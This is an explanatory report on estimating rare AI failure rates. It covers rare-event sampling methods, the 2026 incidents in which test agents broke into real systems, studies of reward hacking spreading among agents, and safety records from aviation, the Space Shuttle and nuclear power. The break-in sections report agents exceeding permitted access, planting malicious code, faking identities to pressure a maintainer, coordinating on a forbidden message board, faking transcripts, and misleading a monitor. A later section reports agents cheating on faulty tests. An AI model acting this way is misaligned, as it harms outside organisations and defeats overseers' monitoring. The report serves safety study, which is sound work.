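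In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure, which may be too rare to find. They retrain the copy of the model step by step, using a signal that is informative even when no failure has occurred. For a deleted database, the signal might be the probability that an agent writes a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy from favouring a few kinds of failure too strongly. The team tested the method on more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using the small models GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The tests that were easiest to verify checked whether particular pieces of text appeared. For the rarest events in those tests, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. The signal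 must cover every important way the failure can happen, or the estimate will again tend to be too low.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, sample rare answers without building an unsafe copy of the model. They take one answer, cut it off at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They keep or reject the new version according to a rule that favours the unusual property under study. Over thousands of these edits, the answers gradually become rarer, and correcting for the rule's bias recovers the original probabilities.

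They used this to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, wrote text that was very hard to read. They could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with about the same number of generated words. For the rarest outputs, doubling the number of edits could change an estimate substantially, though probably not its order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failure, which a yes-or-no outcome such as a deleted file doesn't provide. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

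Liu and colleagues also sample only from the original model. They pause many answers partway through, copy the ones that seem likely to fail and drop some of the others. They weight each surviving answer so that the estimate is correct on average. Poor guesses about which answers will fail make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimate.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the next-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of an unsafe copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. As the original model's share of the blend increases, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line. If a blend that is 60% original fails 1% of the time and one that is 80% original fails 0.1% of the time, extending the line gives one failure in 10,000 for the original model.

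Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that had produced no failure in 100 attempts and tried to identify those that would produce at least one in 100,000. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to rank the requests equally well. Good ranking helps developers decide which requests to study, but it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are right. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison used the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues consider crucial. The straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold for other models or behaviours.

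All of these methods have so far been tried on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Will future queries resemble the test queries?

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and differ only in number. This matters because small changes in a query can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability was about one in a million. The most effective rewording raised it to 19%.

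They also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both groups. The result is encouraging for forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

Pernice and Aranguri also say that the straight line in Jones and colleagues' earlier forecasts may reflect the mix of prompts in the dataset more than the way the model's answers vary. In the experiments on dangerous information, a single AI model wrote the queries from a standard set of instructions. Real users are much more varied, and their queries may not have such a regular tail.

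Users also adapt to the model. In the worked example, one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.7%. If somebody discovers such a query and 10,000 people copy it, they will get about 170 failures, however rare the query was in the test. Well-meaning users adapt too, by rewording or repeating a refused query.

New tools and features can change the mix of requests just as much. Suppose one query in a million asks a model to clean up old files, and the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of these cases. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that is 25 serious mistakes a day. If a new feature makes such requests a thousand times more common, there will be 25,000 a day, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model also has direct access to the files, it could delete the wrong ones itself rather than just give bad advice.

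An update to the model can change the elicitation probability of every query, so the old forecast may no longer apply. Sampling with less compute would help developers repeat the tests after each update. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training agents so that a few test tasks are enough to forecast their worst results in deployment. That could make forecasts more reliable, but they would still depend on the test tasks resembling the real ones.

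None of these methods helps with behaviours that nobody thought to test, because each needs a definition of failure. Researchers using Liu and colleagues' approach can reuse their saved answers if they later change the definition, but samples from an unsafe copy may be useless for the new one. Searching for unusual answers can also turn up surprises. Dorman and colleagues found stories that broke down into one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet had a fairly high probability under the model. But they found these stories only because they were already looking for hard-to-read text.

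The most difficult case is a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in a test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives this as one reason to study very small probabilities. It suggests testing with a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use, even if each input is very unlikely. Researchers might still never find an input that triggers the failure, so ARC wants to estimate the probability of failure from the model's internal activity instead. In ARC's 2024 experiments on very small models, such methods beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

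Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may adapt and put models to new uses, and they leave the effect on their forecasts to later research. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build tests from earlier use or a small trial release. They also suggest updating the forecasts continuously while people use the model, which would reveal gradual changes. This seems a good approach for ordinary use of an established product, but it is weaker for a new tool or a sudden change in use, since the first failures may happen before there is enough new data to revise the forecast.

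### Failures that add up and failures that must not happen once

When each failure does limited harm, such as when a model invents a fact, developers mainly need to know how many failures to expect. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is still useful, and they can correct it once the model is in use.

If a single failure would be catastrophic, developers need to limit the total risk, and they can't wait for failures to correct their estimate of it. Yang and colleagues describe how an AI agent could do irreversible harm with a single action, such as deleting a company's live database or making a financial transaction that can't be undone. The break-ins discussed in the next section show that agents can already affect systems outside a test.

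At 2.5 billion queries a day, a service answers about 910 billion a year. To keep the yearly chance of any catastrophic failure below 1%, the average probability per query would have to be below about one in 91 trillion. The rarest events in the tests by Yang and colleagues were about 90,000 times more likely than that.

Most queries give a model no opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the problem becomes more manageable if we count only the tasks that do. If agents carry out a million tasks a year in which they could do irreversible harm, the same 1% limit allows one failure per 100 million tasks. Yang and colleagues have estimated probabilities that small, but for simple events in short texts by small models. Such events are far easier to check for than failures in an agent's long series of actions.

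The kind of harm also affects which estimation errors are acceptable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often estimated exactly zero because they had found no failures. When the comparison treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the researchers' own method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised heavily. The researchers recommend choosing a method to suit its use. When one failure would be a disaster, an overestimate is usually safer than an underestimate.

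Developers can also stop some failures after the model has made a mistake. If a separate check blocks 99% of an agent's catastrophic actions, the limit on how often the agent attempts them rises from one in 100 million tasks to one in a million. But the check must catch 99% of these rare actions in particular, and a second copy of the same model, used as the check, might miss the mistakes that the first copy makes.

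## What do the AI break-ins of 2026 show about failure rates?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also said how many test runs they had examined, so readers can calculate a failure rate. That rate ranges from one in 12 to one in 69 million, depending on which failures and which runs are counted.

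### The break-ins

The tests measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. A run is one session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment while the tester logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). Testers usually switch off the safeguards that come with released products to learn everything the model can do.

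On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. In all four Anthropic incidents, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

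Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried to abort it, and broke into an outside system when the abort command failed.

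AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so these were incidents rather than accidents by the definitions used here.

Meta and Google had similar cases, described in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

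### Which runs count?

| Runs or transcripts examined | Number | Runs with a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts flagged in Anthropic's later search | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the later search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The first review covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, a rate of about 4 failed runs per 100,000. The later search covered a much wider range of transcripts (records of what a model did) from training, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents that handle parts of a larger task. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known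 incidents and no others as severe, a rate of about 1.5 failed runs per 100 million.

Claude's failure rate per transcript fell almost 3,000-fold between July and September, but the model didn't become that much safer. Most of the extra transcripts probably gave it little opportunity to break into anything, so they increased the denominator without adding failures. Transcripts also differ in size. The runs that led to break-ins each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while a subagent's log may cover only a small part of one job.

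The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. Over another 141,006 cybersecurity tests, the first rate gives six expected failures and a 99.8% chance of at least one, while the second gives a 0.2% chance of at least one. Neither forecast is credible, because the first assumes the configuration error is still there and the second assumes a cyberattack exercise is no more dangerous than an average transcript.

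The rates also can't be applied to ordinary use. At the first rate, the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT reportedly receives each day would lead to about 106,000 break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles.

AISI's rate is much higher partly because it counted attempts against real people and organisations, while Anthropic counted only cases where a model got into a system. AISI's agents also had open internet access throughout, and some had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible to solve legitimately. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

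The rates also varied by model. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 failed in nine of 43, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. By the rule of three, 44 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, even if the runs are independent and the five models are equally safe.

Anthropic's failure rate would be more useful if its denominator counted only the runs in which the internet was actually open and the model had some reason to look for its target there. The 141,006 runs include all those in which access was merely possible.

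### One configuration error

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner company, Irregular. The tests had the same kind of fault, and none of the prompts listed which systems were out of bounds, so the seven failed runs are far from independent.

Four of the seven were repeats of a single exercise, and in each one Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target. While inside the company's system, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created, possibly during other runs of the exercise.

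If the six runs in the first review were independent, the 95% range for the underlying rate would be about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, with the top six times the bottom. If the three incidents are the independent events, the top is 14 times the bottom. If the only independent event is one partner's configuration error, the top is about 220 times the bottom. In that case it makes more sense to measure the rate per test environment than per run, because thousands more runs in a properly sealed environment would not help estimate how often partners leave one open.

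The OpenAI case is an even more extreme example of clustering. According to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), agents coordinated an attack over several days through a shared message board that they weren't supposed to have. To investigate, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

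According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 had taken part in the attack. The attack could count as one failure or as 700. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, it would take about 16 million independent runs to produce 700 failures. OpenAI's agents produced them in one episode because they were working together.

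### How often the conditions arise

The failure rate depends on how often a model meets conditions that invite a break-in, and on what it does when it meets them:

failures per run = share of runs with the trigger × chance of failure once triggered

To study the second factor, Anthropic recreated the conditions with an automated auditor, an AI system that simulates the internet and the people on it. The exercise had no solution within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Such actions included breaking into an outside system, planting malicious code, faking an identity and deceiving a person. Anthropic tried two other scenarios. In one, a model could finish an ordinary programming task only by probing or breaking out of its closed environment. The other was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

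| Model | Severely harmful action in a faulty security exercise | Attempt to leave a closed environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 in the faulty security exercise, but no better than the older Opus 4.7. A model's failure rate also depends on the situation. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of its runs of the security exercise, but never tried to leave the closed environment in the programming tasks. Training matters too. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

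Anthropic gives several reasons not to take the percentages literally. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often real use combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Models also sometimes conclude, correctly, that the recreated internet is fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said that the environment was simulated.

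That last point is only partly reassuring. In the real incident, Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against it. Researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

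Even so, the trigger must have been very rare. If models fail in 31% to 82% of runs with the trigger, the seven known failures imply only about 9 to 23 such runs among 481 million transcripts. If the recreation's failure rates are too high and the true rate is 5%, the seven failures imply about 140 such runs.

Changes in how often the trigger occurs can outweigh improvements in the models. Suppose one run in 100,000 has the trigger. At the failure rates found in the recreation, Mythos 5 would fail in about 8 runs per million and Mythos 5.1 in about 3. If a careless new partner made the trigger ten times as common, Mythos 5.1 would fail in 33 runs per million, about four times Mythos 5's earlier rate.

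Testers can reduce both factors. In one set of reruns, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company 69% of the time. When researchers inserted a notice saying that access wasn't permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The reruns covered one incident and one model, but they suggest that a missing sentence in the prompt contributed a lot to the risk. Anthropic now asks partners to state what is out of bounds, check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen.

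### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic discovered the January incident, which involved Opus 4.6, only in August. Its first review had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and staff found them while preparing material for METR. The first review therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents that had already happened. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in the first three incidents, the two it reached hadn't detected anything.

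The later search found all four known incidents again, which suggests it was more thorough, but a search that catches only three-quarters of such incidents would still find all four 32% of the time. The later search also covered only Anthropic's own records, so it left out what Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. The observed rates are lower bounds for the runs they describe.

Some failures are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the three incidents from July. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. The same faulty reasoning accompanied the attack and misled the monitor,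 which makes it a common cause of the kind that makes backups fail together.

Investigators can't always trust the transcripts. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the OpenAI case were faked. A count based on such records can miss failures no matter how carefully someone reads them.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so it could find cases that Anthropic missed.

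### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also make one another more likely to fail. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a milder failure under controlled conditions. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 AI agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct solution would always fail it. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

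When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automated check labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating on their own. If they act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%, and the expected number of cheats is 1.1. If 94% of the others follow as soon as one cheat is accepted, the chance of at least one is still 69%, but the expected number rises to about ten. Even if only the first success matters, a success is more likely when more agents attempt something harmful.

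Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest agents were more effective, especially before a cheat had been accepted into the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three rounds the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents saw a cheat being accepted and then moved on to a new problem. Those that continued in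 the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only the earlier agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

About 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern to different degrees, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, which is very different from breaking into a company. The experiments are still good evidence that a failure rate measured on agents working alone can be far too low for the same agents in a team.

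### One provider, many losses

Insurers face a similar problem on a larger scale. They call it accumulation risk, the danger that one event will produce many claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) examines this risk for AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for the underlying models. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every product built on it.

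Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million because of an AI failure. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose that 800 of the businesses are split equally among three AI providers, and that their 1% risk comes from faults that hit all of a provider's customers at once. The expected cost is the same, but in about 3% of years the insurer will get at least 267 claims, or about $2.7 billion in losses.

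Real losses would probably be less tightly linked. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several kinds of model, which fail in different ways, and that most developers of AI products keep a backup from another provider. A backup is more useful against an outage than against a subtle error, because someone has to notice the error before switching. Companies also patch flaws quickly. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it about a week later.

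For now, insurers protect themselves mainly by capping payouts, typically in the tens of millions of dollars, and by excluding some losses, such as those from a large outage at a model provider. A cap limits the size of each claim but not how many arrive together, so most of the protection against many claims with a common cause comes from the exclusions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure how many of their customers depend on each provider, which they say nobody tracks systematically.

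### Why incident databases can't supply a rate

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but they don't record how many uses passed without one. Their incident counts also depend on what each entry covers. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI-generated entry on the Anthropic case. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats the break-ins at three organisations, which involved six runs, as one event. The entry is dated 1 September and places the incidents between April and July, so it leaves out the January incident that Anthropic disclosed eight days later.

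The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and press coverage, so its count can rise with public interest in AI even if nothing else changes. Failures that have become routine may no longer make the news, and many companies prefer not to publicise their failures. Trout and colleagues therefore regard the count as a minimum.

They tried to make up for the missing denominator by comparing growth in incidents with growth in use. Their incident index combines the database with lawsuits and with reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They recalculated the result 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and found a decline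 in 44 of them.

This comparison can't give an absolute rate, as Trout and colleagues stress, because the sources measure very different things. A lawsuit involves alleged harm, while a banned account may mean that a company prevented harm. The consistent decline is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as with laboratory accidents, it may reflect a change in reporting rather than safer use. A fall from 10% to 2% in the share of incidents recorded would produce the same 80% drop. Even if use did become safer, the incident index still nearly quadrupled.

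Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, which would improve the count of incidents. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many runs or tasks gave a model a real opportunity to cause the same kind of harm. Only the developers and the businesses that use their models have the records to count those.

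## When do accident rates fall with experience?

A company with records of failures and opportunities to fail could calculate its failure rate for each year and see whether it was falling. But showing that the rate has really changed takes more failures than one might expect.

Suppose a company's AI agents cause four accidents in one year and two in the next, over the same number of tasks. If the accident rate hasn't changed, each of the six accidents was equally likely to happen in either year, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in six tosses is 22/64, so a drop at least this large would happen by luck about 34% of the time. The table shows the same halving with larger numbers.

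| Accidents in the first period | Accidents in the second period | Chance of a split at least this favourable if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 34% |
| 8 | 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 8 | 8% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.7% |

If the agents had carried out three times as many tasks in the second year as in the first, the same counts would be fairly good evidence of improvement. If the risk per task had stayed the same, each accident would have had a 75% chance of happening in the second year, and there would have been only a 4% chance that two or fewer of the six happened then.

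The test assumes that accidents are independent and that nobody chose the periods after looking at the record. If a single fault caused three of the first year's accidents, those three should count as one event, which makes the comparison two events against two. Someone who starts the second period just after a run of accidents will usually find an improvement. A group's accident rate can also fall without anyone learning if its most dangerous members drop out.

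### Airliners

Commercial aviation has the clearest record of improvement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a flight, according to MIT News' *Study*. Their figures include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | One death per | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 2,860 |
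| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 73 |

The risk fell 39-fold, or by about 7% a year. The fall continued through all six periods, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The estimate for any single period is less certain because deaths come in clusters. The study divides countries into three groups. In the two safer groups, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, 123 of them on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the risk in those countries would have been about one in 400 million boardings instead of one in 80 million.

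Single years are even less reliable. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) reports that four billion passengers flew on scheduled flights in 2017 and only seven died in accidents. At the average rate for 2008–2017, about 500 would have died. The series ends before the crashes of a Jeju Air jet in December 2024 and an Air India jet in June 2025, which together killed 420 people on board. Two crashes are too few to show whether the trend has changed.

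The improvement hasn't been equal everywhere. In the least safe group of countries, the risk of death per boarding in 2018–2022 was about one in 2.2 million, 36.5 times the risk in the safest group and slightly worse than the world average for 1998–2007. New airlines can also be less safe than established ones. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* found that the jet carriers that entered the American market after deregulation had, as a group, twelve times the death risk per flight of the established airlines in 1979–1986. Most of the new carriers had no deaths, but together they cut the improvement in American jet safety at the time by nearly half.

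### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that before the Challenger accident, NASA put the risk of losing a Shuttle at one in 10,000 per flight. A newspaper report reposted by collectSPACE gives the managers' estimate as one in 100,000 and the engineers' as closer to one in 100. If the risk per flight were one in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk were one in 100.

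NASA later estimated what the risk had been at each stage, using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways a system can fail and adds up their probabilities. The assessment included what engineers had learned over thirty years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the risk for the first flight at one in 12. The collectSPACE report puts it at one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next sixteen.

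If those last two figures are right, the Shuttle had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimates may be somewhat too high because the people who made them already knew what had gone wrong. Either way, the clean record didn't support the official figures, because after 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the risk was still about one in 8.5.

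The Shuttle also didn't become steadily safer with use. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and ended up almost ten times lower than at the start. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter during launch, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

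No one could have inferred this history from the two losses alone. One happened in the first 25 flights and the other in the next 110. Even if the risk had been the same on every flight, there would have been a 34% chance that at least one of two losses fell in the first 25.

Accident rates for unmanned rockets fell more smoothly. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, and they credit the practice of removing each unexpected fault as soon as its cause became clear. The rates eventually stopped falling, at different levels for different rockets.

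### Nuclear reactors

Two months after the Fukushima accident of 2011, an engineer and an economist wrote in a French newspaper that another nuclear accident in Europe within thirty years was a certainty. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) reconstructs their calculation. At a rate of four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years, Europe's 143 reactors would be expected to have about 1.2 accidents in thirty years. The article treated this expected number as a probability, but the probability of at least one accident at that rate is 71%. Three of the four explosions were part of the same accident, and counting two independent accidents instead lowers the probability to 46%.

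Even that assumes reactors are as dangerous now as in the 1950s. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list ten accidents since 1955 in which a reactor core at least partly melted. Nine happened before 1990, in roughly 5,500 reactor-years, and one in the roughly 9,500 that followed. If the accident rate had been constant, the chance of nine or more happening before 1990 would be about one in a thousand. However, several of the early accidents involved experimental or now uncommon designs, so part of the fall came from building different reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count only the three best-known core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Two happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 11,000. At a constant rate, at least two of the three would fall in the earlier period about 18% of the time.

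The choice of model matters even more for how much a new accident changes the estimate.

| How the model treats the past | Estimated core-melt rate for 2010 | Estimated rate for 2011, after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is the same in every year | 1 in 1,600 reactor-years | 1 in 1,500 |
| The rate changes steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count for more than earlier ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

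Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the last model, in which Fukushima raised the estimated accident rate to about its level thirty years earlier. In their abstract they call the increase tenfold, but by their own figures it is 44-fold. They argue that the accident revealed wider problems. Evidence of waves over ten metres high in the area had emerged in the 1980s, but neither the operator nor the regulator had acted on it.

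But a rate of one in 510 seems far too high, because it implies almost one core melt a year in a fleet of 400 reactors. If the rate had stayed that high, the chance of no accidents in the following ten years would have been about one in 2,500. The model lowers its estimate after each year without an accident, but a rate that changes this much is a poor basis for long-term forecasts.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) used a much broader definition of an accident and counted 174 events since 1946. To limit the effect of missing reports, it focused on those costing at least $20 million. The yearly rate of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped clearly around the time of Chernobyl (1986). The paper found no significant decline after that and estimated the current rate at 0.2% to 0.3% per reactor-year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

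The median loss per accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became relatively more common. After 1980, a loss ten times as large was only about 3.5 times as rare, so the largest accidents contributed most of the total cost. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events. Counting accidents therefore shows little about whether the expected damage has fallen.

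Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within fifty years. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a later analysis of 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2023) put the chance at 50% every 60 to 150 years, which means 21% to 44% within fifty. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95% of nuclear risk to external causes and calculate that reactor designs addressing those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

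### What learning requires

Rockets and airliners became safer partly because their failures kept showing engineers what to fix. Suppose a system starts with N hidden faults, and each causes a failure with its own fixed probability r per use until engineers find and remove it. After n uses, a fault is still there with a probability of about exp(−rn), so on average it adds r × exp(−rn) to the failure rate. Faults with a high r have probably shown themselves by then, and those with a low r add little. The worst value is r = 1/n. Whatever the faults are like, the expected failure rate per use is therefore at most about:

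N ÷ (2.718 × n)

With ten faults, this is 0.37% after 1,000 uses and 0.037% after 10,000. The system can also fail at most ten times in total, because engineers fix each fault after it causes one failure. If one failure in a thousand is catastrophic, the total risk of a catastrophe is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

Whether accident rates fall with experience depends on staff noticing and reporting every failure, and on engineers finding and removing the cause without creating new faults. The system and its uses must also stay similar, or the faults found so far won't be the ones that cause later accidents.

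Aviation offers fairly good conditions for learning from experience. Airliners make a huge number of flights, crews report minor problems, and a fix for one aircraft can go to every other of the same type. Barnett attributes the improvement in safety to collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of safety agencies, although his study measured the trend and didn't test its causes. The Shuttle flew far less often, and NASA kept flying it with known problems. Nuclear operators have had many small accidents to learn from, but they can learn little from a leaking valve about how a plant will withstand a tsunami.

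### Do organisations learn from small failures?

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA kept flying the Space Shuttle even though it knew that hot gas had repeatedly damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers came to accept this damage as normal. Each time the Shuttle returned safely, they took this as evidence that some damage was tolerable. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". On her account, people mostly followed the rules and believed they were being careful, so stricter enforcement of the same rules wouldn't have been enough.

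Contrary to the learning model, a small failure that should have led to a repair was taken as evidence that no repair was necessary. The same thing happened with the foam, which had hit the orbiter on many flights before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia.

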